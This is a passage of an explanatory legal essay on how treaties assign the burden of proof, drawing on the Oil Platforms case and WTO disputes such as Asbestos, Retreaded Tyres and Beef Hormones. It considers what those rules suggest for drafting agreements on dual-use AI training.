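# Burden-Shifting Exceptions in Trade and Environmental Treaties as Models for AI Agreements

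## What does it mean for a treaty to place the burden of proof?

A burden-shifting exception is a treaty rule that forbids or restricts something, allows it on stated conditions, and requires the party that wants the exception to prove that it meets them. That party bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence does not settle a point. In trade law, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state restrict imports to protect health if the state can justify the restriction. In environmental law, the London Protocol on marine pollution forbids dumping waste at sea except for a short list of materials, which require a permit. Some AI laws and draft AI treaties use similar rules, for instance by treating very large AI models as posing special risks unless the developer shows otherwise.

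A case between Iran and the United States shows what that means. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal. Three days later the US Navy attacked two Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States relied on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, and argued that it had acted in self-defence. That argument depended on Iran having fired the missile. Iran denied firing it and suggested that Iraq had.

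Both governments brought experts. The United States produced images of what it said were Iranian launch sites on the Fao peninsula, an analysis of missile fragments from earlier attacks, and a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who said he had watched the missile pass overhead. Iran answered that the sites, which it had captured from Iraq, no longer worked, and that Iraq had suitable missiles and a reason to draw other countries into the war. The International Court of Justice (2003), the main court of the United Nations, found the images too unclear to establish the American case. Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile itself. The officer gave his statement ten years after the attack and had not seen the launch, and the Arabic version he signed left out the missile's bearing.

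The judges did not decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, and held that they did not need to. The United States had to prove an Iranian attack, and it had not. If the rule had instead required Iran to prove that it had *not* fired the missile, Iran would very likely have lost on this point on the same evidence, since nothing before the judges established that Iraq was responsible.

The burden of proof settled that point but not the whole case. The judges also held that attacking the platforms had not been a necessary response to the incidents. They rejected Iran's claim for reparations because the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected. The vote on that claim was 14 to 2, according to UN News' *International Court of Justice* (2003).

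### The WTO and the London Protocol

Arguments about the burden of proof come up in a large share of disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO administers agreements in which its members promise, among other things, not to impose quotas on each other's goods and not to treat imports worse than domestic products. The GATT is the oldest. Another, the SPS Agreement, covers sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules to protect human, animal and plant health. A member that thinks another has broken a promise can ask for a panel, usually three people appointed for the case, to hear both sides and write a report. The report becomes binding unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

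Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom sit on each case. It has had no members since December 2020, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a paper from Japan's trade ministry (METI). The United States has blocked new appointments, arguing that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that the members had never agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026. Members still ask for panels, as Brazil did at that meeting, but a losing state can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the empty tribunal. The United States lodged such an appeal in February 2026 over a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (Kanth, *In a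 twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). Some members have agreed among themselves to send appeals to arbitrators instead. For the other members, who bears the burden of proof matters less than it once did, because a state that fails to meet its burden can leave the defeat under appeal indefinitely.

The London Protocol, adopted in 1996 and in force since 2006, replaces the London Convention of 1972 for the states that join it. The Convention banned outright only the dumping of substances on a blacklist. The Protocol uses a reverse list, which names the substances that may be dumped at sea and forbids all others. Dredged sediment and fish waste are on the list, but anyone who wants to dump even these must first get a permit.

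### The vocabulary of proof

A WTO panel described the usual order of proof in 1999, when the European Communities challenged Section 301 of the US Trade Act, a law that authorises retaliation against foreign trade practices. As the complainant, the European Communities first had to present enough evidence and argument to establish their claims provisionally. The United States then had to answer. The panel would then weigh everything, and if the two sides remained "in equipoise", it would give the benefit of the doubt to the United States as the defending party.

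That sequence contains several ideas, and lawyers have a name for each. The examples below come from the Oil Platforms case, WTO law and ordinary trials.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of production | The duty to bring forward enough evidence for the tribunal to consider a point at all | The United States offered no evidence of military activity on two of the Iranian oil complexes, so on that point the judges had nothing to weigh |
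| Burden of persuasion | The duty to convince the decision-maker in the end | The United States brought images, experts and witnesses on the missile and still failed to convince the judges |
| Prima facie case | Evidence and argument that win unless the other side answers them | A state shows that another WTO member has imposed an import quota |
| Affirmative defence | A justification that the accused party must itself raise and prove | The other member replies that the quota protects public health |
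| Presumption | A conclusion that the tribunal draws automatically from a fact | Once a state proves a breach of a WTO agreement, the panel normally presumes that the breach harmed it |
| Standard of proof | How convincing the evidence must be | "More likely than not" in many civil trials, "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones |
| Standard of review | How closely a tribunal re-examines a decision that a state has already made | The United States asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging its own security needs |

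The WTO's members never wrote a general rule on who bears which burden, as Horn and Mavroidis (2009) point out in *Burden of Proof in Environmental Disputes in the WTO*, so the tribunals developed one case by case. For example, the Appellate Body classed the GATT's general exceptions as affirmative defences in the WTO's *United States* (1997), a ruling on Indian wool shirts. Usage also varies. Horn and Mavroidis use "burden of persuasion" for the amount of proof that obliges the other side to respond, which is closer to the threshold for a prima facie case than to the duty in the table. They also warn against assuming that the burden changes sides each time a party responds, because tribunals look at all the evidence together.

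The standard of proof determines how often the burden decides the result. Suppose, as a simplification, that a tribunal can assign a probability *p* to an accusation being true, and that the side with the burden must show that its position has a probability of at least *t*. If the accuser must prove the accusation, the accuser wins when *p* is at least *t*. If the accused must disprove it, the accused wins only when 1 − *p* is at least *t*. So whichever side has the burden loses when *p* is between 1 − *t* and *t*. If *t* is barely above 0.5, this range includes only near-ties, but if *t* is 0.75, it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

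The judges in the oil platforms case seem to have set a high standard of proof. The United States had attacked a second group of platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. Searchers found other mines in the area with serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and again held that the United States had not proved its case. On a more-likely-than-not standard, the United States might well have won the point. Judge Higgins voted for the result but, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, criticised the judgment for not identifying the standard of proof it applied. Drafters who assign a burden without a standard invite the same problem, because the tribunal then decides how wide the band of doubtful cases will be.

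### Who must prove, when, and who decides

Drafters can choose separately which side has to prove its case, whether it must do so before or after it acts, and who decides whether it has succeeded. Discussions of the burden of proof often treat these three choices as one.

American merger law shows the difference between the first two. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait before completing it. But to block the deal, the government must persuade a court that the merger would harm competition. A duty to wait therefore does not by itself put the burden of proof on the party that waits.

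The oil platforms case combined the choices differently, because the United States acted first and had to justify itself later. Judgment came sixteen years after the first attack, and by Iran's account the 1988 attack had stopped all activity at one complex for four years. When the burden of proof applies only after a state has acted, a court can find that the act was unlawful, which may lead to compensation, but the ruling comes too late to prevent the act. Whether that is good enough depends on how far the harm can be repaired.

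The United States argued that it had considered the attacks necessary in good faith and that its judgement deserved some deference. The judges disagreed, holding that the requirement of necessity in self-defence was "strict and objective" and that they would apply it themselves. Some treaty exceptions, however, have self-judging clauses, whose wording lets a state argue that it may decide for itself whether the exception's conditions hold. If that argument succeeds in full, the burden of proof has little practical effect, because the state doesn't have to convince anyone else.

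Trade and environmental treaties combine these choices differently. Article XX of the GATT, which contains its general exceptions, is an after-the-fact defence. A state acts first and must justify the act to a panel if another state challenges it and proves a breach. The SPS Agreement gives states a conditional right. A state also acts first, but the challenger has the initial burden of showing that the state has not met the conditions. The London Protocol uses a closed list with permits, so an applicant must satisfy a national authority before dumping anything at sea.

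### Why the choice matters for dual-use AI

Most of what goes into an AI model is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips, often thousands of them, and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A cluster of chips that trains a model to design medicines can also train one to design toxins. Much of the code is general-purpose, and the data overlap too. For example, developers can use samples of flawed software to train a model to repair security holes or to exploit them. They can also retrain a finished model for a new purpose, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

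Suppose a treaty banned training models for cyberattacks but allowed training them for cyberdefence. Inspectors could count the chips at a site, check its electricity use and estimate how many arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), a training run used. They would then know roughly how large the run was but very little about its purpose. Access to the code and data would help, but a defensive project needs to know how attacks work, so its materials could look much like those of an offensive one. If the evidence is this unclear, the project goes ahead when the accuser has to prove a prohibited purpose and stops when the developer has to prove a permitted one.

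In the *Sea Isle City* incident, the doubt came from the particular facts: no missile fragments, unclear pictures and a late witness. With AI, much of the doubt comes from the technology itself, so it would recur from project to project, and the burden of proof would decide ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons face the same difficulty because they allow work with dangerous substances for peaceful purposes but forbid it for hostile ones.

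Drafters can avoid part of the problem by basing a rebuttable presumption on something inspectors can measure. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that follows automatically from a fact unless the affected party disproves it. A law might presume that any training run above a set number of FLOP is dangerous. Regulators can estimate a FLOP count far more easily than they can establish an intention. But if the developer may rebut the presumption by proving a permitted purpose, the two sides must still argue about purpose, and the ambiguity now counts against the developer.

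## How does GATT Article XX make a state justify its own measure?

Article XX lets a state keep a measure that breaks the GATT's basic trade rules if the state proves that the measure serves a listed purpose and that it applies the measure fairly. The complainant must first prove the breach, and the respondent then bears most of the burden of proof.

GATT Article XX has ten lettered paragraphs, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017). Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals" and paragraph (b) those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (d) covers measures necessary to enforce other laws that comply with the GATT, such as rules against consumer fraud. Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the state also restricts production or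 consumption at home. The others cover narrower matters such as prison labour, national treasures and goods in short supply. The opening paragraph, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, governs all ten. Under it, a state may not apply its measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or to a disguised restriction on trade.

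The burden of justification falls on the state that restricts trade because open trade is the GATT's starting point. If a government bans a poison and another state proves that the ban breaches the GATT, the complainant need not also show that the poison is safe. In a lecture for the United Nations, Mavroidis (2025) remarks that readers are surprised to find even non-discriminatory health protection among the exceptions, and asks why it is not the rule. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose a starting point. If they copied Article XX's structure but began from a ban on certain training runs, a state that wanted to carry out such a run would have to justify it.

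### Proving a breach

The complainant must first show that the respondent has breached one of the GATT's basic obligations. Article XI prohibits import bans and quotas, and a breach is usually easy to prove. Article III requires a state to treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products, and proving a breach can take much more evidence. The complainant must show that the products are alike, that the measure affects their sale or use, and that the imports are treated less favourably.

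To prove a breach of Article III, a complainant must show more than different treatment. South Korea once required small shops to sell either imported or domestic beef, but not both. In the ruling that Weiler and colleagues reproduce, the Appellate Body held that separating the two did not by itself breach Article III. The complainants had to show that the system made it harder for imported beef to compete, and they did.

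The general rule on proof comes from the WTO's 1997 ruling on Indian wool shirts. The United States had restricted imports of the shirts under a transitional safeguard, which the WTO's textiles agreement allowed when a surge of imports seriously damaged a domestic industry or threatened to. India argued that the safeguard was an exception to the general bar on new textile restrictions, so the United States should have to prove that it qualified. The United States answered that the word "except" in the agreement meant only something like "provided that". It also warned that India's theory would turn many ordinary treaty rights, including the special treatment of developing countries, into exceptions.

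A respondent that invokes Article XX as a defence has to prove it. The Appellate Body reasoned that whoever asserts a fact, complainant or respondent, must prove it, though the evidence needed for a prima facie case varies from dispute to dispute. It described Article XX's paragraphs as "limited exceptions" from other obligations, "in the nature of affirmative defences", and thought it "only reasonable" that the party raising such a defence should establish it.

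It treated the textile safeguard differently. The textiles agreement was transitional, due to end once the ordinary trade rules fully covered textiles and clothing. The safeguard was a "fundamental part" of the members' rights and obligations during that transition, and negotiators had balanced those rights and obligations carefully. So India had to prove that the United States had not met the safeguard's conditions. India lost the argument about the burden, but it met that burden and won the case.

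This distinction is less secure than it may look, because both provisions let a state restrict imports on certain conditions and neither specifies who must prove to a panel that those conditions are met. The Appellate Body inferred who bears the burden from the role it thought each provision played in the overall bargain. Drafters who don't assign the burden explicitly are relying on a later tribunal to see the bargain as they did.

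### Proving that a measure is "necessary"

A respondent whose measure breaches the GATT must show that the measure serves a purpose listed in one of Article XX's lettered paragraphs. It must also show that the measure has the link to that purpose that the paragraph requires. A conservation measure need only "relate to" its purpose, while a health measure must be "necessary", which is a stricter test.

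In the Korean beef case, the Appellate Body held that "necessary" is much closer in meaning to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to". A panel weighs the importance of the interest at stake, the measure's contribution to protecting it, and the harm to trade. It then compares the measure with alternatives, and the measure is not necessary if the state could reasonably have used a less trade-restrictive one that protected the interest equally well.

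Taken literally, that comparison would require the respondent to prove a negative, namely that no better measure exists. The WTO Appellate Body addressed this problem in *US – Gambling* (2005), a case under the WTO's services agreement, whose exceptions article is modelled on Article XX. Antigua had challenged three US federal laws that prohibited remote gambling, including online gambling. The United States defended them as necessary to protect public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and underage gambling.

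The Appellate Body held that a respondent need not list every conceivable alternative and explain why each would fail. It called that an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden". Instead, the two sides take turns:

1. The respondent makes a prima facie case that its measure is necessary, with evidence on its importance, its contribution and its effect on trade.
2. The complainant may name a less restrictive alternative.
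3. The respondent must then show that the alternative would not achieve the level of protection it has chosen, or that it is not reasonably available. An alternative may be unavailable because it exists only in theory, costs too much or poses serious technical difficulties.

The respondent still has to prove necessity overall, but it does not have to rule out alternatives that nobody has named. The panel had ruled against the United States for refusing to consult Antigua about other ways of controlling gambling, but the Appellate Body held that consultations are a process with an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with an actual law. Antigua had offered no other suitable alternative, so the American laws passed the necessity test.

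The panel can check the respondent's claims against the structure and operation of the law, and against what legislators and officials said about it. Governments usually leave this kind of public record of why they passed a law. A developer may leave much less evidence of why it trained an AI model, so a similar test would be harder to apply to a training run.

### Proving fair application

The last step is the chapeau, and here too the respondent has to prove its case. The rule dates from *US – Gasoline* (1996), the first dispute that the Appellate Body decided. The case concerned the Gasoline Rule, an American fuel-quality regulation that measured each domestic refiner against its own fuel from 1990 but held importers to an average standard unrelated to the fuel they sold. The Appellate Body accepted that the regulation related to conserving a natural resource, clean air, but found the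 unequal treatment of importers unjustifiable. METI's *Justifiable Reasons*, a chapter of the Japanese trade ministry's guide to WTO law, cites the ruling for the burden of proof and explains that the respondent bears it because it benefits from the exception.

Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that it is a mistake to make the respondent prove that its measure meets the chapeau's conditions. Those conditions are negative, since the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction. If whoever asserts a fact must prove it, the complainant should prove the discrimination it alleges. Rangel also points out that a respondent reaches this step only after showing that its measure serves a legitimate purpose.

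The objection has some force, especially since the Appellate Body was unwilling to make respondents prove that no alternatives existed. But the present rule has a practical reason behind it, which is that a state that treats two countries differently generally knows why, and the complainant may not. If complainants had to prove that the reason was bad, a respondent could gain by saying little.

The burden of proof made a difference in *US – Gambling*. The United States argued that it banned remote gambling by everyone, foreign or American, but another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared on its face to permit some remote betting on horse races within the country. Because the United States had to disprove discrimination, doubt about what the Act allowed counted against it. The panel concluded that the United States "has not demonstrated that it does not apply" its prohibition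 in a discriminatory way, and the Appellate Body upheld the result. The United States could have argued in the alternative that any discrimination was justified, but it did not.

A respondent that fails at the chapeau is better off than one that fails earlier because, as METI explains, it has to change only how it applies the measure, not the measure itself.

### Asbestos: a defence that succeeded without being needed

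In 1997 France banned asbestos, whose fibres cause cancer when people inhale them. Canada challenged the ban, and the European Communities defended it on France's behalf.

Canada first had to prove a breach, so it argued that chrysotile, the type of asbestos in dispute, was "like" the PVA, cellulose and glass fibres that French manufacturers could still use. The panel agreed, but the WTO Appellate Body disagreed in *EC – Asbestos* (2001). Chrysotile differed from the other fibres in structure and chemical composition and was a known carcinogen, so Canada faced "a very heavy burden" in showing that it nevertheless competed with them in the market.

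The Appellate Body concluded that Canada had not proved that the fibres were alike. Canada had shown that they shared a small number of uses, chiefly in cement products, which accounted for 90 per cent of French chrysotile imports. But it had also said that asbestos had some 3,000 commercial applications, and the record contained no evidence about the uses that did not overlap. Canada also offered no evidence on whether buyers saw the fibres as substitutes, because it considered buyers' preferences irrelevant. One judge would have held that the fibres were definitely *not* alike, but the others would not, so the ruling on this point rests on a gap in Canada's evidence.

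France had no breach to justify, but the Appellate Body still reviewed the panel's findings on Article XX because Canada had appealed against them too.

All four scientists the panel consulted agreed that chrysotile-cement products were dangerous to health. Canada objected that the panel had not quantified the danger. The Appellate Body answered that Article XX allows a panel to assess a risk in qualitative terms.

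On necessity, Canada proposed "controlled use" as an alternative, which meant letting people work with asbestos under safety precautions. But France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. The panel found that the precautions could still leave workers with a significant risk, and that their effectiveness was especially doubtful in the building industry and among people doing their own home repairs. The Appellate Body held that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt a measure that would prolong the risk it wanted to end.

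The wording of this part of the ruling predates a change in the law. The Appellate Body upheld a finding that the European Communities had made a prima facie case that no reasonable alternative existed. Four years later, in *US – Gambling*, it relieved respondents of that burden. The change would have made little difference to France, because Canada had already proposed an alternative.

Canada's last argument was that where scientists disagreed, the panel should follow the preponderance of the evidence. The Appellate Body rejected this, drawing on its earlier ruling about hormone-treated beef. It held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected" scientists, and that a panel need not side with the majority. This makes the respondent's task much easier than the term "affirmative defence" suggests. The respondent has to prove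 that a health risk exists, but it can do so with evidence that most experts find unpersuasive.

The panel had also found that France satisfied the chapeau, and Canada did not contest that on appeal. The defence therefore passed every step.

### Retreaded tyres: a good aim, badly applied

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread on the old casing, because they wear out sooner than new ones and add to the country's waste. Mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in the water that collects in discarded tyres. Tyre dumps can also catch fire and leak toxic substances.

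The ban sharply reduced European firms' exports of retreads to Brazil. Tyrepress' *WTO Rules Brazil Must Allow Retread Imports* (2007) reports that these exports fell from more than 7,800 tonnes in 2001 to 373 tonnes in 2004, and that the firms' share of Brazil's retread imports fell from about 95 per cent to 16 per cent. Those figures imply that imports from everywhere else grew from roughly 400 tonnes to nearly 2,000 over the same period.

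The European Communities easily proved a breach, because Article XI forbids import bans. Brazil then had to show that its ban was necessary to protect health. The panel accepted that it was, reasoning that a Brazilian driver who cannot buy an imported retread will buy either a new tyre or a locally retreaded one. The new tyre lasts longer and may be fit for retreading later, while the local retread reuses a casing that would otherwise have become waste. Either way, Brazil ends up with fewer waste tyres.

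In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the panel found that Brazil's import ban would lead to fewer waste tyres but did not estimate how many fewer. The WTO Appellate Body said an estimate would have been "very useful", but accepted the reasoning because the panel had checked each assumption against the evidence. It rejected Brazil's argument that an import ban could be necessary even if it made only a marginal difference. A respondent defending a measure that restricts trade so severely must show that the measure contributes materially to its goal. It can do this with forecasts or well-supported reasoning about the future, which matters for policies whose benefits take years to appear.

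The European Communities then named alternatives, several of which were already part of Brazil's policy. For example, Brazil required manufacturers and importers to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones they sold. The Appellate Body held that such schemes complemented the ban and could not replace it. Landfill, stockpiling and incineration carried health risks, and recycling was too expensive to use on enough tyres.

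A state can make its own burden easier to meet by setting an ambitious target, and this helped Brazil considerably. WTO tribunals let a state choose its own level of protection, and Brazil had set out to reduce the risks from waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible". Almost any alternative looks inadequate against that target. Brazil formally had to show why the alternatives would not do, but uncertainty about their safety helped its case. The panel doubted incineration, for example, partly because it was still unclear whether the emissions might harm health at any level.

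Brazil lost at the chapeau. It had exempted tyres imported from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case against the ban before a Mercosur tribunal. The panel accepted the exemption because Brazil was obeying a binding ruling, and so had not acted arbitrarily, and because few tyres had come in under it.

The Appellate Body reversed that finding. It held that the reason for discriminating must be rationally connected to the purpose that justified the measure. Complying with the Mercosur tribunal's ruling had nothing to do with protecting Brazilians from waste tyres, and retreaded tyres from Uruguay become much the same waste as those from Europe. The exemption worked against Brazil's aim, and it did not matter that the quantities were small. The Appellate Body added that Brazil could have raised a health defence before the Mercosur tribunal but had decided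 not to.

Brazilian courts had also granted injunctions that let local retreading firms import used tyres as raw material, even though Brazil banned those imports too. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Appellate Body counted these imports as a further reason why Brazil failed the chapeau.

The burden of proof had little effect on this outcome because neither side disputed that the exemption existed or why Brazil had introduced it. The decision depended on what counts as a good reason.

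Brazil also did not have to open its market, despite the headline in Tyrepress. The Appellate Body had accepted the ban itself, so Brazil could in principle comply by ending the exemption and enforcing the ban against everyone, although this would have revived its dispute with Uruguay. The ruling came late for European exporters, because a measure defended after the fact stays in place while the parties argue. USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* dates the ruling to 3 December 2007, three years after the exporters' sales had fallen by about 95 per cent.

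### How often the defence succeeds

Public Citizen has long argued that the exceptions are close to useless. It published a count titled *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the WTO's "General Exception"* during negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a regional trade agreement. Rangel updated the count in February 2022 and found two successes in 48 attempts over the WTO's first 26 years.

| Outcome | Attempts |
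|---|---|
| Tribunal did not consider the defence | 8 |
| Measure did not serve a listed purpose | 9 |
| Measure was not "necessary" or did not "relate to" the purpose | 17 |
| Measure failed the chapeau | 12 |
| Defence succeeded | 2 |

Rangel counted attempts under both Article XX and the matching article of the services agreement, but only where the final tribunal had found that the measure broke a WTO rule. That excludes *EC – Asbestos*, in which the Appellate Body accepted the defence but found no breach. Complaints that a single panel heard together count as one, but a respondent that invoked several paragraphs is counted once for each paragraph that the tribunal analysed separately. The count leaves out disputes from before 1995.

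The 96 per cent failure rate is not far above the rate at which respondents lose WTO cases in general, which is about 91 per cent of those that reach a final ruling, by Public Citizen's own figures. Governments presumably tend to bring cases they expect to win and to settle or drop many others. Health and conservation measures that nobody challenges are not counted. The figures therefore show that the defence rarely succeeds once a state has lost on the breach, but they are a poor guide to how many legitimate policies the GATT prevents.

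Voon (2019), in *Remarks by Tania Voon*, had offered a more favourable reading. Voon agreed that successes were rare and knew of only three, including *EC – Asbestos*. But Voon said that measures typically fail the chapeau because they discriminate, and that a state can benefit from the exception once it removes the discrimination. On this view, the low success rate reflects how governments apply their policies more than hostility to the policies' aims.

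Rangel's breakdown supports part of that argument. Tribunals rejected the link to a listed purpose in only nine attempts, six of which concerned paragraph (d), on enforcing other laws. Health and conservation defences made up more than 40 per cent of all attempts, but only one failed on this ground. The breakdown therefore gives little reason to think that tribunals refuse to recognise health or environmental aims.

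However, only 12 of the 38 defences that tribunals considered and rejected failed at the chapeau, so the figures do not show that discrimination caused most of the failures. That number is probably too high. Three of the 12 appear to come from a single dispute over Indonesian import licences, in which the panel went straight to the chapeau. Rangel assumed for simplicity that Indonesia had passed the earlier steps.

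The largest group, 17, failed because the measure was not linked closely enough to its purpose. According to Rangel, every failure on necessity since the tyres ruling has involved doubts about how much the measure contributed to its goal. The respondent bears the burden on that question, and the complainant need not name an alternative. Respondents who relied on "necessary" failed that test 61 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for those who only had to show that a measure "related to" its purpose. The paragraphs containing these terms cover different subjects, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that what a respondent must prove can matter as much as bearing the burden of proof.

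Rangel proposes that complainants should bear the burden under the chapeau, and that states should either decide for themselves what is necessary, as some security exceptions allow, or face an easier test. Rangel also proposes, following the law professor Timothy Meyer, that a measure should fail only if discrimination was its predominant objective. That would help a government whose law contains political compromises, as Brazil's did. It would also make the case depend on motive, which is often harder to prove than the effects of a law.

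The two successes in Rangel's count fit Voon's account well. Both were American conservation measures that lost at first and passed after the United States revised them. One was a ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected that the United States had negotiated with some countries and not others, and had insisted that exporting countries adopt essentially the American programme. The United States revised its rules and negotiated more widely. Malaysia challenged the new version, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before imposing a ban. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected this argument and upheld the ban, because such a requirement would have let any country in the talks block the policy by refusing to sign. The other success, a labelling scheme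 for tuna caught without harming dolphins, followed 17 years later, after more than one round of revisions.

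## Who has to prove what in disputes over food safety and precaution?

Under the SPS Agreement, states have the right to restrict food, animals or plants to protect health, and a state that challenges a restriction must first show that the restriction doesn't meet the agreement's conditions. Most of those conditions concern science. The restricting state needs evidence of a risk and normally a risk assessment, which is a study of the potential for harm. If there is too little evidence for an assessment, the state may still act provisionally, as long as it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure.

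The challenger therefore has a heavier initial burden than under GATT Article XX, where the restricting state must prove its own defence. But it also has more grounds for complaint. Neven and Weiler (2006), in *Japan*, a comment on a dispute over apples, emphasise that the SPS Agreement constrains health measures even when they involve no discrimination or protectionism. A government that bans an additive in all food, domestic and imported, can break the agreement solely because it lacks scientific support for the ban.

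### What the agreement requires

Six provisions matter most for the burden of proof.

| Provision | What it says in plain words |
|---|---|
| Article 2.2 | A state may apply a health measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows |
| Article 3.1 | Where an international standard exists, a state must base its measure on it, unless the agreement provides otherwise |
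| Article 3.2 | If a measure conforms to the international standard, a panel presumes that it complies with the SPS Agreement and the GATT |
| Article 3.3 | A state may choose more protection than the standard gives, if it has a scientific justification or follows the rules in Article 5 |
| Article 5.1 | A state must base its measure on an assessment of the risks, appropriate to the circumstances |
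| Article 5.7 | Where the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, a state may act provisionally on the information it has, but must seek more and review the measure within a reasonable time |

In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), known as *EC – Hormones*, the WTO's Appellate Body explained how the parts of Article 3 fit together. A state can adopt an international standard in full, which gives its measure a rebuttable presumption of lawfulness. If it adopts only part of the standard, it gets no presumption but is not penalized. It can also aim for more protection than the standard offers, but it then needs a risk assessment.

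The panel in that case had treated "based on" and "conform to" as synonyms. That reading would have required every state to follow the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food-standards body, even though Codex issues them only as recommendations. The Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer wording.

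### Beef hormones and the word "exception"

The dispute concerned six hormones, three natural and three synthetic, that farmers give cattle to make them grow faster. The European Communities banned this use and refused meat from treated animals, wherever they had been raised. Codex had standards for five of the hormones, and Europe chose a higher level of protection than those standards implied. The United States and Canada complained, and the same three panellists heard both cases.

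The panel ruled that the SPS Agreement generally puts the burden of proof on the state that imposes a measure, for three reasons. First, many of the agreement's provisions begin with "Members shall ensure that". Second, Article 5.8 obliges a state to explain its measure when an exporting country asks. Third, Article 3.2 presumes that a measure conforming to an international standard is lawful, and the panel inferred from this that a state departing from the standard must justify doing so.

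The Appellate Body called this ruling "bereft of basis" in the agreement. A state's duty to ensure something does not determine who must later prove that the state neglected it. Requests under Article 5.8 usually come before a dispute, and the answers may help the exporting country build its case. The third reason was a non sequitur, because an agreement can reward states that follow a standard without imposing a special burden of proof on those that do not. Such a burden would often amount to a penalty.

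The panel had also called Article 3.3 an exception to the general duty in Article 3.1, and had put the burden on Europe, as under GATT Article XX. The Appellate Body again disagreed, finding that Article 3.1 does not apply at all to a state that has chosen a higher level of protection under Article 3.3. It called that choice an "autonomous right", though a conditional one. It said the complainant's duty to make a prima facie case "is not avoided by simply describing that same provision as an 'exception'".

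So for each provision, the panel should have first asked whether the United States and Canada had presented enough evidence and argument to show a breach. Europe had to answer only if they had.

Proving that no adequate risk assessment exists is manageable in practice, because the complainant can use Article 5.8 to ask for the state's reasons. If the state produces nothing, or produces studies that found the product safe, the complainant has most of its case. The Appellate Body concluded from the record, in a footnote, that the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case on five of the hormones even though the panel had not required them to. The result therefore stayed the same, even though the Appellate Body had reversed the panel's rule on the burden of proof.

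### Why Europe still lost

Europe lost because its studies did not support its ban, even though the WTO Appellate Body interpreted Article 5.1 generously. Under that interpretation, a state may rely on an assessment by another government or an international organisation. The assessment need not find any minimum amount of risk, and it may consider dangers that no laboratory can measure, since what matters is harm in "the real world where people live and work and die". The state may also follow a minority of scientists, as the Appellate Body repeated three years later in the asbestos case. But the assessment must reasonably support the measure, a requirement the Appellate Body called a "rational relationship".

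Europe relied on several kinds of evidence:

- A European expert report from 1982 and reports from an international committee on food additives, known as JECFA, from 1988 and 1989 looked directly at hormones in meat. They concluded that using the five hormones to promote growth was safe if farmers followed good practice.
- Studies by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and articles by individual scientists, found that hormones of these kinds could cause cancer. They did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle.
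- Dr Lucier, a scientist who spoke at the panel's meeting with experts, estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated animals.

The Appellate Body noted that Lucier's estimate, if realistic, could mean up to 371 cancers in the European Union. That figure applies the estimate to the whole population of 371 million, but Lucier was talking about women, so about half as many cancers would be a fairer reading. The Appellate Body set the estimate aside because it did not come from Lucier's own research on hormone residues in meat, and so could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues.

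For the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), Europe had no specific study. The United States and Canada had assessments of MGA but refused to submit them, saying they were confidential. Europe objected that the panel should not have tolerated this. It lost on MGA anyway, because the complainants had to show that Europe had banned MGA without assessing the risk, not that MGA was safe.

The complainant bears the initial burden, but that burden concerns the other state's preparation more than the danger itself, which is easy to miss in the term "conditional right". Canada and the United States therefore had a much lighter burden than if they had needed to prove that treated beef harms nobody.

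Europe also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones. The panel had excluded problems of control from risk assessments. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that an assessment may cover the dangers of misuse and the difficulty of policing it, but found that Europe had not done such an assessment. An AI treaty with a similar rule could let a state restrict code or chips because of what some users might do with them. The state would need to study that particular kind of misuse, however, because general evidence that AI can be dangerous would have the same weakness as the cancer studies Europe relied on.

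### What precaution adds

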